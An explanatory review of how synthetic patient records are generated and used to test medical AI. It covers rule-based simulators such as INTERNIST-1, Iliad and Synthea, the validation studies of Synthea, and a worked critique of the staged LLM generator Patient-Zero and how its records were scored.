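# Synthetic patient records for testing medical AI without real clinical data

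## What synthetic patient records are and why testers want them

A synthetic patient record is a medical record of a person who does not exist. A set of rules, a statistical model or a language model produces it, and it can range from one row in a table to a chart covering years of hospital visits. Researchers use such records to train software, to share data without exposing real patients and to teach medical students. They also use them to test medical AI by having the system read the invented chart or question the invented patient and comparing its answers with answers they set beforehand.

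The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines synthetic data as artificially created data that generally mirror the structure and relationships of actual patient data but hold no real information about any individual. Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues (2025) adopt this definition in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development*. They also found that drug researchers often use "synthetic control arm" to mean a comparison group of real patients from outside the trial, whose records are not synthetic in the FDA's sense.

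Most published tests of medical language models don't use data from real patients. (A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage, which lets it answer questions and write documents. Large ones are called LLMs.) *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) counted 4,609 peer-reviewed studies between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,048 (23%) used data from real patients, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and 1,704 used exam-style tasks. Reviews of single specialties found a similar pattern. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* (2025) found that 45 of 187 studies used real patient data, while another 48 didn't describe their methods well enough to show where the data came from. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (2026) found that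 21 of 31 studies used synthetic vignettes or curated cases. None of these figures measures the use of full synthetic records, since a simulated scenario may be only a paragraph long and a curated case may be based on a real patient.

Most research on generating synthetic data has focused on uses other than testing. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models*, reviewed 59 biomedical studies and sorted them by purpose: training a model on synthetic data alone, supplementing real training data, or protecting privacy. Their table has no separate category for testing.

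### What a test case has to contain

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital chart that a hospital or clinic keeps on a patient. *Electronic Health Records and Their Benefits*, from the US government's health IT office, lists the usual contents: demographic data, medical history and diagnoses, progress notes, vital signs, test results, treatment plans, immunisations, allergies, prescriptions, radiology images and billing information.

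A test case needs the patient's age and sex, because these affect which diseases are likely, and a history of illnesses, operations and medicines. It needs symptoms and how they change over time, because chest pain that comes on when climbing stairs and fades after five minutes is a different problem from chest pain that has lasted six hours at rest. It also needs the physical examination findings, the laboratory and imaging results with their numbers and dates, and the diagnosis. It can leave out billing information.

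A test also needs scoring criteria, which no hospital chart includes. The answers testers score a system against are called the ground truth. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026) built a benchmark (a shared test with fixed scoring) of invented patients in *Synthetic Hospital*. One patient is a 58-year-old man with three hospital encounters over sixteen months. The model receives his chart, and the scorer has a list of three acute diagnoses the model should recover, each weighted for severity, and a separate list of 20 key findings a good summary should mention.

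### Why real records make awkward tests

Hospitals are the obvious source of charts, but Park and colleagues list several obstacles to getting them: privacy regulation, ethics board review, data use agreements, requirements to remove identifying details, and each institution's own rules. Some hospitals have released de-identified records, but these collections tend to be narrow, closed to the general public, and hard to share.

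To use MIMIC, a widely used family of de-identified hospital datasets, a researcher must complete a course in human-subjects research, apply for credentials at PhysioNet, the online repository that distributes the data, and wait for approval, which may take several business days. Students and postdocs must also name a supervisor. A university group can manage these steps, but the terms of the agreement matter more. Signers promise not to share access with anyone else and to use the data only for scientific research, so a team that builds a test from MIMIC cannot post the charts on the open web for others to download. Signers also promise to report any passage that might identify someone, which suggests that de-identification can miss things.

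These terms are most restrictive when the system under test is a commercial language model, because such models usually run on their developer's servers and the tester would have to send the charts there. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that the agreement prohibits giving third parties access to the data, including through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. The notice also sets conditions for researchers who use a cloud service. The provider must not retain the data, train on it, or let any human review it. PhysioNet adds that a provider's promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, and strongly recommends models that run on the researcher's own machines. The prohibition is hard to reconcile with the conditions for cloud use, and a cautious ethics board could well read the notice as a ban.

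Real patient charts are also incomplete, because clinicians leave out a great deal. For *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) video-recorded 49 visits at five US Department of Veterans Affairs clinics and compared the transcripts with the clinicians' notes. Fewer than half of the issues that patients raised appeared in the notes. Close to half of the notes contained information that the reviewers could not verify from the transcript. When the clinician brought up a psychosocial matter, 92% of notes included it, compared with 45% when the patient brought it up.

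Forty-nine visits in one region is a small sample, but an earlier study that Weiner and colleagues cite had similar results. Actors posing as patients carried hidden recorders on 105 visits to 36 physicians, and the researchers counted 455 findings missing from the notes and 181 that the notes reported falsely. The gaps also differ between specialties. In a small randomised pilot, *Effect of pre-visit computer-assisted history-taking with a structured copy-ready summary* (2026), ordinary notes contained a median of 75% of the expected items in rheumatology and 10% in orthopaedics.

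This is a serious defect for scoring. Suppose a model reads a chart and reports that the patient is probably depressed, but the chart's list of diagnoses doesn't include depression. The model may have invented the problem, or it may have picked up a real one that the clinician never recorded. A scorer who has only the chart cannot tell which. Such a scorer would also give full marks to a model that repeats a false finding from the chart. Park and colleagues rank this second among their objections to using real records as a benchmark, after the difficulty of sharing them.

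### Two sources for an invented patient

Knowledge-derived generation builds records from textbooks, guidelines, encyclopedias or published statistics, without using any individual patient's record. *Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a disease and information about it from medical reference sources. It samples a patient's age, sex, circumstances and habits according to known frequencies, and an LLM then writes symptoms and examination results to fit.

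In data-derived generation, developers train a model on real patient records and sample new records from it. HALO, one of the systems in the review by Rao and colleagues, learns from real health records that follow patients over time and produces new ones with similar patterns. Records made this way can match a hospital's population closely. They also reproduce the gaps in the hospital's records, because such generators reproduce only what clinicians documented, as Park and colleagues point out. Developers need access to real records before they can begin.

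Usage of these terms varies. Marchi, Schmiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating methods for inferring co-occurring diseases*, distinguish knowledge-driven, data-driven and hybrid generation. They class the simulator Synthea as data-driven, whereas Park and colleagues describe it as rule-based. Here, records count as knowledge-derived if no individual patient's record served as input. They can still draw on published statistics, which summarise real patients only in aggregate. A borderline method comes from van Velzen, van der Willigen and colleagues (2025), who in *Privacy-, linguistic-, and information-preserving synthesis of clinical documentation through generative agents* have LLMs write new notes using authentic records as templates for structure and language. They don't train a model on those records, but the records are still input, so the method is not knowledge-derived. The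 discussion below covers knowledge-derived records, with data-derived ones included for comparison.

An LLM that writes a whole chart in one pass can easily contradict itself, for instance by prescribing a drug on page three to which the patient is allergic on page one. Developers mainly guard against this in two ways. In staged generation, the model writes the record in ordered steps, and each step takes the earlier ones as given. Validators are automated checks that accept a draft or send it back for the model to revise or discard. Some validators are deterministic rules in ordinary code, such as that a diagnosis must precede its treatment, a man cannot be pregnant, and a heart rate must lie within what a body can sustain. For contradictions that are hard to put into code, developers use an LLM verifier, which reads the draft and looks for them. Lai and colleagues use both kinds of validator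 at every stage. In the 2025 preprint of their review, Rao and colleagues report that people took part in the evaluation in only 44.1% of the 59 studies.

Testers also use language models in two other ways. A patient agent is a language model that plays the patient in a conversation and must keep to a fixed record. An LLM judge scores another system's answers against written criteria, which saves physicians' time when the answers are free text and can't be scored by simply comparing words. The judge can make mistakes, so testers need to check its scores against human ones.

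### Privacy, realism and ground truth

Testers want a synthetic patient record to reveal nothing about any real person, to resemble what the system will process in practice, and to have a ground truth definite and complete enough to score against.

Knowledge-derived records start with a lower privacy risk, although an LLM's training text may include real case histories. Privacy is harder to protect in data-derived records. In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) write that tables generated from real patients' data pose a greater privacy risk the closer they are to the originals, but lose clinical validity as they move further away.

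Record-level realism means that a single record reads as a plausible, coherent chart. Population-level realism means that a set of records has the frequencies and correlations of a real patient population. A set can have either without the other. For example, five hundred flawless charts of patients with rare tumours would each convince a physician, but together they would not resemble the patient population of a real clinic.

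Which level matters depends on the purpose of the test. Park and colleagues want to know whether a model can work through a difficult chart, so they care mostly about the single record. For a program that raises alarms, the population matters a great deal. If a program flags 90% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not, nine in ten of its alarms are correct on a test set where half the patients are ill. In a clinic where one patient in a hundred is ill, only about one in twelve of the same program's alarms is correct.

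The clearest advantage of synthetic patients is that the developer can decide the ground truth before writing any records. Marchi and colleagues turned to synthetic data for this reason after comparing two statistical methods for predicting diagnoses in patients with chronic pain. The more elaborate method brought no substantial gain. With real data they could not determine under what conditions it would have performed better, because nobody knew how strongly the patients' characteristics were related to their diseases.

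These demands conflict. In a textbook case of appendicitis, a young man has pain that began around the navel and moved to the lower right of the abdomen, with fever, nausea and a raised white cell count. This patient is invented, so no one's privacy is at risk, and scoring is easy because there is one right answer and every finding supports it. But a real chart for such a man might record the pain as "RLQ x2d", keep the white cell count in a separate table under the wrong date, and include a line from an old template stating that his appendix was removed years ago.

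Success on tidy synthetic records is weak evidence that a model will succeed on messier real ones. Score transfer is the problem of how well results on synthetic cases predict results on real patients or real records, and some researchers already discount their own scores because of it. *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* (2025) reports high accuracy on synthetic records of advanced lung cancer but treats this as an upper bound, because records written by LLMs probably lack the private shorthand, ambiguity and internal contradictions of real ones.

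A developer can make the case messier by deleting a result or planting the false line about the appendix. This makes the chart more realistic but harder to score. If the deleted result would have settled the diagnosis, a model that answers "uncertain" may deserve more credit than one that guesses correctly, and the scoring criteria have to allow for that. Unlike with a hospital chart, though, the developer knows what is missing.

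## Rule-based simulators: INTERNIST-1, Iliad and Synthea

Medical schools wanted invented patients long before there were language models to test. Students on a hospital ward see a narrow range of diseases, and having specialists write practice cases by hand was slow and very expensive. In the 1980s, several research groups realized that programs they had already built to help physicians with diagnosis could also generate cases.

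INTERNIST-1 and its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), used a knowledge base of about 600 diseases in internal medicine. For each disease, the knowledge base lists the findings (symptoms, physical signs and test results) that patients may have, with a number from 1 to 5 for how often each finding occurs in patients with that disease. To make a diagnosis, the program starts with a patient's findings and looks for diseases that could explain them. To invent a patient, a programmer reverses the process by picking a disease and drawing a random number for each of its findings to decide whether the patient has it.

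### Findings that depend on each other

This simple procedure produces unrealistic patients. Parker and Miller (1989) explained in *Creation of Realistic Appearing Simulated Patient Cases Using the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base* that the "flat" knowledge base was inadequate for simulating patients because a disease's findings are not independent of one another.

Fever and chills, for example, tend to occur together. Suppose that 60% of patients with some infection have fever and 40% have chills. If a program draws each finding separately, the share of patients with chills but no fever is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16, or 16%. Now suppose that in real patients with this infection, chills never come without fever. The two populations look like this:

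| Findings | Drawn separately | Chills only with fever |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and chills | 24% | 40% |
| Fever alone | 36% | 20% |
| Chills alone | 16% | 0% |
| Neither | 24% | 40% |

Fever appears in 60% of patients and chills in 40% in both columns, so a developer who checked only the frequency of each finding would miss the error. With ten such pairs in one disease, about 83% of the invented patients would have at least one combination that never occurs in real patients.

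Some combinations of findings are obviously impossible, such as pregnancy in a man. Chin and Cooper (1989), in *Case-based tutoring from a medical knowledge base*, discuss an early simulator by de Dombal that held the frequencies of 35 findings in six abdominal diseases. Nothing in a table of that kind rules out such combinations. A later program, TEST, took its cases from INTERNIST-1's knowledge base and did generate patients with inconsistent findings. Chin and Cooper give the example of a leaking mitral valve. Patients with this condition often have a notched P wave on the electrocardiogram, and they often have atrial fibrillation, but they can't have both at once because atrial fibrillation abolishes the P wave.

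The thorough remedy is to model causes, so that one disease process produces both the fever and the chills. The CPCS project tried this with INTERNIST-1 and got clinically consistent patients. But the knowledge base had already taken 25 person-years to build, and Chin and Cooper cite an estimate that converting it would take roughly ten times as much work. Parker and Miller also judged a full causal model impractical. They instead used the knowledge base's existing "properties", which record in a shallow way how findings relate to each other.

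Chin and Cooper used the same properties in KBSimulator, a teaching program that covers 31 cardiovascular diseases and about 350 findings. They grouped findings that exclude each other, such as male and female, and findings that largely repeat each other, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit, which both measure red blood cells. The program picks at most one finding from each group. This works well for haemoglobin and haematocrit, but it would be a problem for fever and chills, because a case could never list both. Four people tried KBSimulator and thought its patients were realistic, though Chin and Cooper call this feedback anecdotal.

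Iliad, a diagnostic program from the University of Utah, handled findings that occur together better. Its developers first met the problem in diagnosis, where the program counted fever and chills as two separate pieces of evidence and so overstated the certainty of its conclusions. *Iliad Training Enhances Medical Students' Diagnostic Skills* (Lincoln, Turner and colleagues, 1991) reports that the developers tried deleting the dependent findings, but this left too little detail for a good teaching case. They then grouped related findings into clusters.

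Cundick, Turner and colleagues (1989), in *ILIAD as a Patient Case Simulator To Teach Medical Problem Solving*, describe how the program builds a case. It picks a disease at random, with common diseases more likely. If it picks toxic nodular goitre, an overactive thyroid with lumps, it makes the patient under 50 with a probability of 5%, 50 to 60 with 20%, and over 60 with 75%. It gives the patient a goitre that a doctor can feel with a probability of 90%, and signs of a raised metabolism with a probability of 50%. These signs form a cluster of twelve findings, including sweating, weight loss and tremor, and the program determines whether the patient has the cluster before it generates the individual findings. When findings differ only in how specific they are, Iliad starts with the most general, so a patient with lung cancer can have a prolonged daily cough only if the program has already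 given him a cough.

The Utah group did not rely on the generator without human review. Cundick and colleagues describe a plan to check record-level realism by having an expert read a large sample of cases for absurdities, and then to check population-level realism by seeing whether the program produced combinations of findings that commonly occur together in real patients. For a trial with 100 medical students, Lincoln and colleagues used real cases where they could get them and generated cases where they could not, and two physicians reviewed each case. The students made fewer diagnostic errors on the kinds of cases they had trained on.

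Iliad also scored students by comparing the probability of their diagnosis with that of its own most probable diagnosis, and it calculated both from the knowledge base that had generated the patient. A student would have lost marks for a correct diagnosis if the knowledge base was wrong. Any test built this way has the same limit, because its ground truth is only as accurate as the knowledge used to create it. The limit also applies to training data. Ravuri, Kannan and colleagues (2018) used expert systems to generate simulated patients for training diagnostic models, and a model trained this way will tend to learn the expert system's mistakes along with its knowledge.

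### How Synthea simulates a life

Each case in these programs described a patient at a single moment. Cundick and colleagues list Iliad's inability to represent the stage of a disease or the order of events among its limitations. The American Board of Family Practice, which wanted simulated patients for recertifying doctors, needed histories that developed over time. *Simulating Patients with Parallel Health State Networks* reports that medical experts found it hard to describe a patient's overall health as a single state, and that the attempt produced many awkwardly defined states. The researchers instead let each patient move through several networks at once, and described the patient's health at any moment by their position in each network.

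Synthea works in much the same way. It is free, open-source software from MITRE, a not-for-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. According to Meeker, Kallem and colleagues (2022) in *Case report*, it was originally meant to produce realistically coded health records for software testing. The first version covered the ten most common reasons for visiting a primary care doctor and the ten chronic conditions that do the most harm in the United States.

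A run starts with a population. For a simulated Massachusetts, the developers used real figures on age, race, income and education for each census tract, town and county. The software then creates each person at birth and advances time, by default in seven-day steps, while the person passes through a set of disease modules.

A module is a state machine, which is a flow chart with a marker for the patient's current position. Synthea's *Generic Module Framework* divides the boxes on the chart into two main kinds. Control states govern movement. A Guard, for instance, holds a patient until some condition is true, such as being male and at least 40, and a Delay holds a patient for a set or random length of time. Clinical states represent medical events, such as the onset of a disease, a prescription or an operation.

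Where several arrows leave a box, the module gives each one a probability, and a random draw decides which the patient follows. Module authors take the probabilities from published statistics and the order of care from clinical guidelines. Anaemia is a complication of many diseases, so WorldVistA's *Incorporating Anemia Submodule into Various Synthea Disease Module* instructs authors to add a path to it in the modules for heart failure, colorectal cancer, lupus and several others, and to set the weight of each path from prevalence statistics. The independence problem therefore recurs between diseases, because Synthea's patients have related diseases together at realistic rates only if an author has written the relationship in.

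In Synthea, a patient can develop diabetes and remain undiagnosed until the next routine check-up, which may be one to three years away. Some patients die with conditions that never reach their charts. According to the documentation, the software records only the date of diagnosis in the chart, so a tester who wanted to know whether an AI system could detect a disease early would need to get the date of onset from the simulation itself.

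*Synthea* (Hall, 2017), a set of slides from one of the developers, follows a man named John949 Smith292 through the appendicitis module. He is born on 25 March 1947 and enters the module that day. Nothing relevant happens until 23 July 2013, when the module gives him appendicitis and a ruptured appendix. He goes to the emergency room, where both diagnoses enter his record. The same day, he has a blood test, moves to an inpatient bed and has his appendix removed. The module adds "History of appendectomy" to his list of conditions, and he leaves hospital on 27 July.

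Synthea can export John's record as a spreadsheet file, as readable text, or in FHIR and C-CDA, two standard formats for exchanging patient data between hospital systems. The record's sequence of events is sound, but it contains far less than the textbook case of appendicitis. The version on Hall's slides includes no pain that began around the navel, no fever and no examination, and the blood test has a date but no result.

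### The 2019 check against quality measures

Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, tested whether Synthea's patients receive realistic care. They calculated four quality measures on SyntheticMass, a ready-made population of 1,193,439 synthetic Massachusetts residents. US health authorities and insurers use these standard statistics to judge hospitals and health plans, so real rates were available for comparison.

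The synthetic population mostly matched the real one. The average age was 40 (39.1 in the real population), 51% were women (51.6%), and 30.9% of adults had high blood pressure (33.4% nationally). The exception was obesity, which affected 62.6% of synthetic adults but 23.3% of real ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that synthetic patients who become obese never lose the weight, or that the developers lacked good calibration data.

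The quality measures came out as follows. COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date with colorectal cancer screening, ages 50 to 75 | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Died within 30 days of admission for a COPD flare-up | 0.7% (3 of 409) | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| The same, counting any admission of a patient with COPD | 4.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
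| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% (0 of 207) | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| High blood pressure brought under control | 0% (0 of 241,311) | 74.5% | 69.7% |

The paper also gives different values for two of these numbers, 63% for screening in its abstract and 5.7% for the wider COPD count in its text. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern, in which Synthea came close to the national rate for whether patients receive a service but did badly on their later outcomes.

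Small sample sizes don't explain the failures. At the Massachusetts rates, about 29 of the 409 COPD patients would have died, and about six of the 207 joint replacements would have led to complications. The chance of seeing no complications would be roughly one in 400. The wider COPD count includes admissions for other reasons, so its better result isn't comparable with the real rates.

Chen and colleagues trace the gaps to how authors write the modules. Synthea's patients get care that follows guidelines, whereas real doctors often depart from them and real patients vary in how they respond to treatment. Some outcomes are also missing. Of the eight complications that the joint replacement measure counts, Synthea used a code only for pneumonia. No synthetic patient's blood pressure came under control, because, as far as the researchers could tell, the software did not model the effect of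 treatment.

These gaps make the records unsuitable for some tests of medical AI. The simulated patients have no complications after surgery, so testing a program that looks for them would show only how often it raised false alarms. A program that flags uncontrolled blood pressure would be right every time it flagged a patient diagnosed with high blood pressure. However, Chen and colleagues found matching public measures for only four of Synthea's 38 modules, and they accept that simpler modules might have done better.

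### Changes since 2019 and later comparisons

Synthea has grown a good deal since then. Health IT Buzz's *Accelerating Patient Centered Outcomes Research Through Synthetic Health Data Generation* (2022) reports that in 2019 ONC, the US government's health IT office, began a project to add data on opioid use, children and patients with complex needs. ONC's *Synthetic Data Challenge Factsheet* (2022) lists sepsis and the treatment of opioid addiction among the chosen topics. In it, ONC asks that each new module have a clinical care map, reliable figures for how common the disease is, and a way to check the module's realism.

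Other countries have adapted the software. NHS England explains how to build modules from the care pathways in British national guidelines. *Synthetic data within a common data model for artificial intelligence applications* (2025) describes a Colombian version with an added pregnancy module, which simulated 10,637 pregnant women distributed according to the country's 2018 census. New modules let the software cover more diseases, but a module that follows a guideline step by step will have the fault that Chen and colleagues found unless its author also includes the ways care goes wrong.

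Wagner and Blacketer (2024) later reported a more favourable population comparison in *Evaluating Synthea*, though the test was easier. They generated 1,162,848 synthetic Californians with version 2.7 and compared them with state and federal figures. They measured the match by standardised mean difference, counting anything up to 8% as very close and anything above 30% as poor. The average difference across counties was 3.6% for coronary heart disease and 8.9% for high blood pressure, with Synthea's rates lower than the official ones. Hospital admissions differed by 9.2% on average, excluding 2020, when the difference was 33.6%. The worst match was the oldest age group, at 117%.

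Wagner and Blacketer compared rates of disease and hospital admission. Synthea's developers can set these rates from published statistics. Wagner and Blacketer did not recalculate the four quality measures, so their results are no evidence that Synthea's simulation of outcomes after treatment has improved. They also cite 2023 work by Hodges and colleagues, who found the medication data unreliable without an added tool to vary the prescriptions.

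### A diagnosis test built from Synthea patients

Researchers still use Synthea when they need synthetic patients quickly, and Lai and colleagues use it as a baseline for their own generator, Patient-Zero. *Innovative digital twin framework for early risk detection and personalized perinatal healthcare* (2026) uses 500 synthetic women only to check that a monitoring system can process its data streams, and states that such data cannot replace validation on real patients.

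Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026) needed more from it for *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, which studies what happens when people describe their symptoms to a chatbot and leave out something important. Their software asks follow-up questions, chosen from a large database of diseases and symptoms, and passes the answers to a language model. To test the software, they needed patients whose unmentioned symptoms they already knew.

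The researchers ran Synthea for Florida and generated 4,884 patients. They dropped those without a suitable diagnosis and recorded symptoms, then set aside 451 patients for the test. These patients provided 1,034 cases with 32 diagnoses. Each case had about eight symptoms on average. The researchers hid roughly half of them at random and kept only cases where the remaining symptoms fitted more than one diagnosis. When the software asked about a symptom, a simple program looked it up in the patient's full list and answered yes or no.

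Five language models put the exact diagnosis first in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases with the follow-up questions, and in 0.6% to 11.0% without them. Part of this gain probably comes from the labels. Viral sinusitis is the right answer in 300 of the 1,034 cases, so a program that always gave that answer would score 29%, far above any of the models without the questions. The scorer accepts only Synthea's exact wording, so "acute sinusitis" earns no credit. When Abbasian and colleagues gave credit for the right broad category of disease, the models scored 89.0% to 90.8% with the questions and 74.7% to 83.8% without them.

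The follow-up software also gives the model a ranked list of the diagnoses that are still possible, in standard medical terms. No model in the experiment received such a list without the questioning, so the results cannot separate the effect of the patient's answers from the effect of seeing the candidate diagnoses. The mix of cases is also narrow, with three minor respiratory infections making up 67.8% of them. A tester could draw equal numbers from each diagnosis instead, but the frequencies would then not match those in any clinic.

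Abbasian and colleagues acknowledge that their cases contain no real patient language, with its misspellings and mixed concerns. This follows from the format of Synthea records. *Generation of a Realistic Synthetic Laryngeal Cancer Cohort for AI Applications* describes each record as a whole medical history in structured items that refer to clinical dictionaries. Such records are well suited to testing whether software can import a file, find patients who are due a colonoscopy, or spot two drugs that a patient should not take together. Because they contain no notes, they cannot show whether a language model can interpret "denies chest pain" or detect that the surgeon and the ward doctor disagree.

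Some developers write the notes afterwards, and the laryngeal cancer paper mentions a group that turned Synthea's output into plain language. But John Smith's appendicitis record contains only his age and sex, some dates, two diagnoses, a blood test and an operation. It doesn't include where the pain began or what the surgeon felt when she pressed on his abdomen, so the writer must get these details elsewhere. If a language model supplies them, someone has to check that they agree with the coded record and with each other.

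## Patient-Zero: writing a record in four stages

Patient-Zero, from Lai and colleagues at Tsinghua University in Beijing, generates records in stages to supply the symptoms and findings that a Synthea record lacks. They first posted the work in September 2025 and have since rewritten much of it, changing the set of specialties and adding new comparisons. The "zero" refers to its use of no real patient records, which is why they claim it carries zero privacy risk.

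The design fits in one line:

p(P | c) = p(E | S, B, O) × p(S | B, O) × p(B | O) × p(O | c)

Here c is the disease and P is the finished record. The stages follow the terms on the right-hand side from last to first. The term p(O | c) is the probability of a disease outline O given the disease. To produce the outline, an LLM condenses reference material into a structured summary of how the disease looks when mild, moderate or severe, what is incompatible with it, and which signs indicate danger. The term p(B | O) covers the patient's background B, such as age, sex, habits, past illnesses and family history. Then p(S | B, O) covers the course of the symptoms S in that patient, and p(E | S, B, O) covers the examination and test results E, which have to agree with everything written so far. The record consists of B, S and E, while the outline guides the writing but is not part of the record.

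The formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any way of writing a record. An LLM that writes a chart in one pass also conditions each sentence on the earlier ones. The benefit of staging is practical, because each stage has its own instructions and reference material, and the software can check a stage before the next one builds on it. The published prompts don't strictly follow the formula. One prompt produces both the background and the symptoms, and the prompt for the outline has slots for the patient's profile and severity, which should come later according to the formula.

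Lai and colleagues used medical knowledge from the Baidu Health Encyclopedia and a Chinese clinical reference collection to generate 60,000 records covering 98 diseases in six specialties. Each disease has about 600 records on average, so a mistake in one encyclopedia entry could affect hundreds of them. Some disease labels also overlap. Stroke, cerebral infarction and cerebral ischaemia are separate entries, although infarction is the most common kind of stroke, so a test built on these labels would have to accept more than one answer for some patients.

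### Choosing the patient before writing the text

Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Critic–Adviser–Reviser Cyclic Refinement* that records written directly by an LLM had unrealistic proportions of men and women and tended to show only the most typical form of each disease. Patient-Zero therefore uses ordinary code to draw each patient's attributes at random, according to set frequencies, before the LLM writes any text. These attributes include age group, sex, pregnancy, ethnicity, income, place of residence, smoking, drinking, diet, exercise and manner of speaking.

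The documentation of *PatientZero Generator*, a third-party reimplementation for psychiatric diseases, shows such frequencies in practice. One file holds population-wide figures, and a second overrides them where a disease differs. In the template for social anxiety disorder, a patient is a child with probability 0.25, an adult with 0.70 and elderly with 0.05. The patient is female with probability 0.55, and the illness is mild, moderate or severe with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. These weights are only an example, but anyone who adds a disease has to cite the published source for each set of weights and explain how they converted its figures.

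The probability of drawing a whole profile v, made up of attributes v₁ to vₙ, for a disease d is then

p(v | d) ∝ valid(v) × p(v₁ | d) × p(v₂ | d) × … × p(vₙ | d)

where valid(v) is 1 if the profile satisfies a list of constraints and 0 if it does not. Without that first factor, this is the "flat" method that failed in INTERNIST-1, applied to the patient's background instead of the findings, and it loses correlations in the same way.

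Constraints restore some of the correlations lost when attributes are drawn separately. Suppose that half of a clinic's adult patients are women and 4% of its adult patients are pregnant. Drawing sex and pregnancy separately gives 2% pregnant women and 2% pregnant men. A constraint can discard the pregnant men, but pregnant women still make up only 2 in 98 of the remaining patients, about half the true share. Constraints do even less for correlations that are only tendencies. Heavy drinkers are more likely to smoke, but some have never smoked, so a yes-or-no rule should not exclude that combination. To reproduce such a correlation, the developer has to draw the two attributes together from their joint frequencies, as Patient-Zero does for height and weight.

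Drawing the disease first does create some correlations across the whole set of records. If liver disease has its own high frequencies for obesity and for drinking, then obese drinkers will turn up among the liver patients more often than elsewhere. Lai and colleagues checked this in 5,000 synthetic patients:

| Condition | Lower-risk group | Higher-risk group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 3.71% (young or not obese) | 23.64% (old and obese) | 6.37 |
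| Lung disease | 12.24% (young smokers) | 46.11% (old smokers) | 3.77 |
| Fatty liver or liver dysfunction | 6.78% (lean non-drinkers) | 61.69% (obese drinkers) | 9.10 |

All three ratios are in the right direction, but the paper doesn't compare them with real-world ratios, so it doesn't show that their sizes are right. Both lung groups consist of smokers, so the ratio of 3.77 measures the effect of age, not smoking. The percentages also depend on how many records of each disease the set contains, so they don't measure the prevalence of liver disease among people who drink.

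A separate comparison covered nine attributes, one at a time, in 200 records. Chi-square tests, which measure how far counts stray from expected ones, found no significant difference from the target frequencies for any attribute. Low-income patients made up 39.0% of the records against a target of 39.9%, and Hispanic patients made up 17.0% against a target of 14.3%. On average, matching an attribute's target exactly would have required moving 3.5% of the records to another category.

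This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the sampler draws from the same frequencies that serve as targets. The comparison shows that the sampler works and that the constraints did not distort its output much, but not that the frequencies describe any real population. In places Lai and colleagues claim a match with the real world, but they also make the narrower claim that the population follows "selected epidemiological priors encoded by the knowledge base". In the first version they warned that the records leave out regional differences, seasonal disease and unequal access to care. The test is also coarse. With 200 records, a share that should be 50% can be off by almost seven percentage points and still pass. Age is divided into only three bands, so a match on age doesn't show whether appendicitis patients cluster in their teens and twenties, as real ones do.

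### A case of appendicitis

Acute appendicitis is one of the 98 diseases, and a run for it might go as follows.

The first stage produces the outline. For appendicitis, it starts with the textbook symptoms and their usual timing. It also covers severe cases, in which the appendix bursts and the whole abdomen becomes rigid, and older patients, who may have little fever. It rules out the disease in anyone whose appendix has already been removed, and for young women it lists ectopic pregnancy and a twisted ovary as other possible diagnoses.

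In the second stage, the code draws an adult woman of 24 who isn't pregnant, lives in a city, has a middle income, has never smoked and drinks moderately. It also draws a severity, in this case moderate. The LLM turns these attributes into a person, Mei Tan, an office worker with mild asthma, no previous operations and a father with high blood pressure. If the LLM gave her a childhood appendectomy, every later stage would build on an impossible patient.

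The third stage sets out when each symptom began and how it changed. Mei noticed a dull ache around her navel twenty hours ago and skipped dinner. About eight hours later the pain had moved to the lower right and become sharp, and it now gets worse when she walks or coughs. She has vomited once and has felt feverish since the morning. Her abdomen has not gone rigid, because the case was drawn as "moderate".

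The fourth stage supplies the results. Her temperature is 38.1°C and her pulse is 98. Pressing on the lower right of her abdomen hurts, and releasing the pressure suddenly hurts more. Her white cell count is 14.2 × 10⁹ per litre, with 84% neutrophils, and a pregnancy test is negative. Ultrasound shows a blind-ended tube, 9 mm across, that does not flatten under the probe. The record includes a pregnancy test only because the second stage produced a 24-year-old woman, and the ultrasound has to match a moderate case that began less than a day ago.

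At this stage, Patient-Zero prompts the LLM to describe the signs of the disease without naming it, so the ultrasound report does not contain the word "appendicitis". This makes the chart less realistic, because a radiologist would normally write "consistent with acute appendicitis". But without this rule, the system under test could copy the diagnosis from the report, and the chart would not be usable as a test.

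The rule covers only the examination results. Lai and colleagues print in full the record of a 54-year-old woman with neurofibromatosis type 1, a genetic disease that causes growths on the nerves. The diagnosis appears by name in her medical history, so a tester who wanted a model to work it out would have to delete that line first.

### How much staging improves the records

Lai and colleagues had an LLM judge, GPT-4.1, score each record for consistency (whether the symptoms, history and diagnosis make sense together) and completeness (whether the record has all the clinical sections that medical references call for). Records that GPT-5 wrote without the stages scored 70.76 for consistency, compared with 99.12 for Patient-Zero's records.

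Some of this gain was built into the comparison. GPT-4.1, the judge, is also the LLM verifier that checks Patient-Zero's drafts during generation and sends contradictory ones back. Patient-Zero's records had already passed a check by the same model before judging, while the one-pass records had not. If GPT-4.1 tends to miss some kind of contradiction, it would miss it during both verification and judging.

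Consistency scores also depend heavily on the judge. When Ning and colleagues had three judges score the same one-pass records, the results were 87.9, 70.2 and 77.8. A single score such as 70.76 is therefore not very informative by itself, and only scores from the same judge can be usefully compared.

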